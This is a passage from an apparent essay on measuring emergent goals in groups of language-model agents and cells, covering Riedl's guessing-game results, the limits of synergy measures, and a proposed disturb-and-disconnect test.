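| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |
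| Qwen3 | 51% | 71% | 58% |

Personas raised the success rate in every model, but adding the instruction to think about others lowered it again in three of the four. By contrast, *An Active Inference Model of Collective Intelligence* (Kaufmann, Gupta and Taylor, 2021) simulated two simple agents searching for food on a ring and found that they did better when they could infer each other's beliefs, and also when they shared a goal. But those agents had a built-in method for using what they inferred, whereas a language model has to work one out.

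Among Riedl's GPT-4.1 groups, those with more of both synergy and redundancy in the first ten rounds did better (p = 0.014), though neither measure predicted success alone. This fits the game, since agents need to work toward the same total while making different guesses. Such comparisons are hard because a group stops when it wins, so the groups that fail have longer to develop elaborate patterns.

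Qwen3's failures are especially relevant to owner-wiping. Its agents sometimes treated the group's error as their own and reasoned in circles because 8 had seemed too low and 9 too high, with no whole number in between. If ten agents are together 7 short and each adds 1, the group overshoots by 3. The instruction to guess midpoints encouraged the mistake, but the failures still show how a signal without an owner can keep a group stuck if nothing makes the members respond differently from one another.

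The experiment covers a single game without communication, and its test on pairs can't detect synergy that appears only among three or more agents. It also provides little evidence about larger goals, because every agent is instructed to help the group reach the number.

### Why these measures cannot show a goal

Riedl and Rosas want researchers to call a system's behaviour emergent only if it carries synergistic information about an outcome that matters to the task. This would improve on noting that a team beat its members, since the team might have won because one member was lucky or because it used more computing power. They also ask researchers to state what they counted as the parts, the outcome and the time step, since different choices can give different answers.

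Synergy doesn't require a connection between the parts. If two strangers toss coins in different cities, their results provide one bit of synergy about whether the coins match. That synergy exists because someone chose to ask whether they match. Measuring synergy over time, as Riedl did, rules out cases this simple, but a pattern over time can exist without a goal, as it does in weather, which has plenty of structure that no single parcel of air contains.

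The measures can also miss a goal that a system maintains perfectly. If a heating system holds a room at exactly 20 degrees, the temperature never varies, so its mutual information with every part of the system is zero. An observer would have to disturb the room, such as by opening a window, to see the controller at work.

Riedl and Rosas accept a version of this limit, warning that synergy in observed data does not establish causation and that researchers have to intervene to test for it. They cite a study by Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues of attention heads, the components that let a language model draw on earlier text. Removing the heads with the most synergy harmed performance on complex tasks more than removing redundant ones. Riedl assigned instructions at random, so the experiment also shows that the instructions changed how the groups behaved, but it does not show that any group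 had a goal of its own.

### The disturb-and-disconnect test

A stronger test combines Levin's experiments on setpoints with this advice about causes. For the library team, it might go as follows.

1. Choose the state that the team supposedly defends, and write down in advance what would count as restoring it. In the version where each copy reads only one page, this might be a catalogue in which no two books have the same number.

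2. Disturb that state and block the usual repair. The experimenter could give fifty books the same number and also disable the program that normally assigns new ones. A team that only follows a routine should fail here, while one that pursues the state may find another way to reach it.

3. Run the same disturbance on copies that have no links to one another. If they restore the catalogue just as well, the links aren't responsible.

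4. Cut one link at a time. The experimenter could hide the authors' names, stop one copy from reading its neighbours' pages, or give one copy different weights. The repair should suffer when the cut removes something that binds the team. If hiding the names made no difference or even helped, that would be evidence about owner-wiping in particular.

5. Test each member alone. If a single copy still tries to make all the numbers unique, the goal is its own. If removing one particular copy ends the repair and that copy holds the whole plan, the team has a manager, and the goal is the manager's.

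The two cells with opposite setpoints show why it matters to block the usual repair. Their stalemate at 5.24 and 4.76 would pass a test that only disturbed the cells and then separated them, since neither cell works toward those levels alone. But the resting point of a stalemate moves when the connection changes. If an experimenter halves the flow between the cells, they settle at 5.45 and 4.55. A real setpoint should stay the same as long as the system has some way to reach it, and the corrections should stop once it does.

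Riedl's game would be easy to adapt. After a group hits 137, the experimenter could keep the game going and make one agent guess 0 from then on. The other nine would have to notice and change their guesses, for example to seven 15s and two 16s. Sending false feedback to one agent at a time would then show which agents the recovery depends on. To look for a group-level goal, though, the experimenter would also have to remove the aim from the agents' instructions and give each one only a local rule.

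Even a careful version can give the wrong answer. Cutting a link may do nothing because another link covers for it, as can happen with the flatworms' many gap junction genes, so experimenters may have to cut several links at once. A cut can also do damage unrelated to binding. A copy that loses the shared notebook loses its instructions as well as contact with its teammates, so a fair comparison would give it a private notebook with the same instructions and none of the others' notes.
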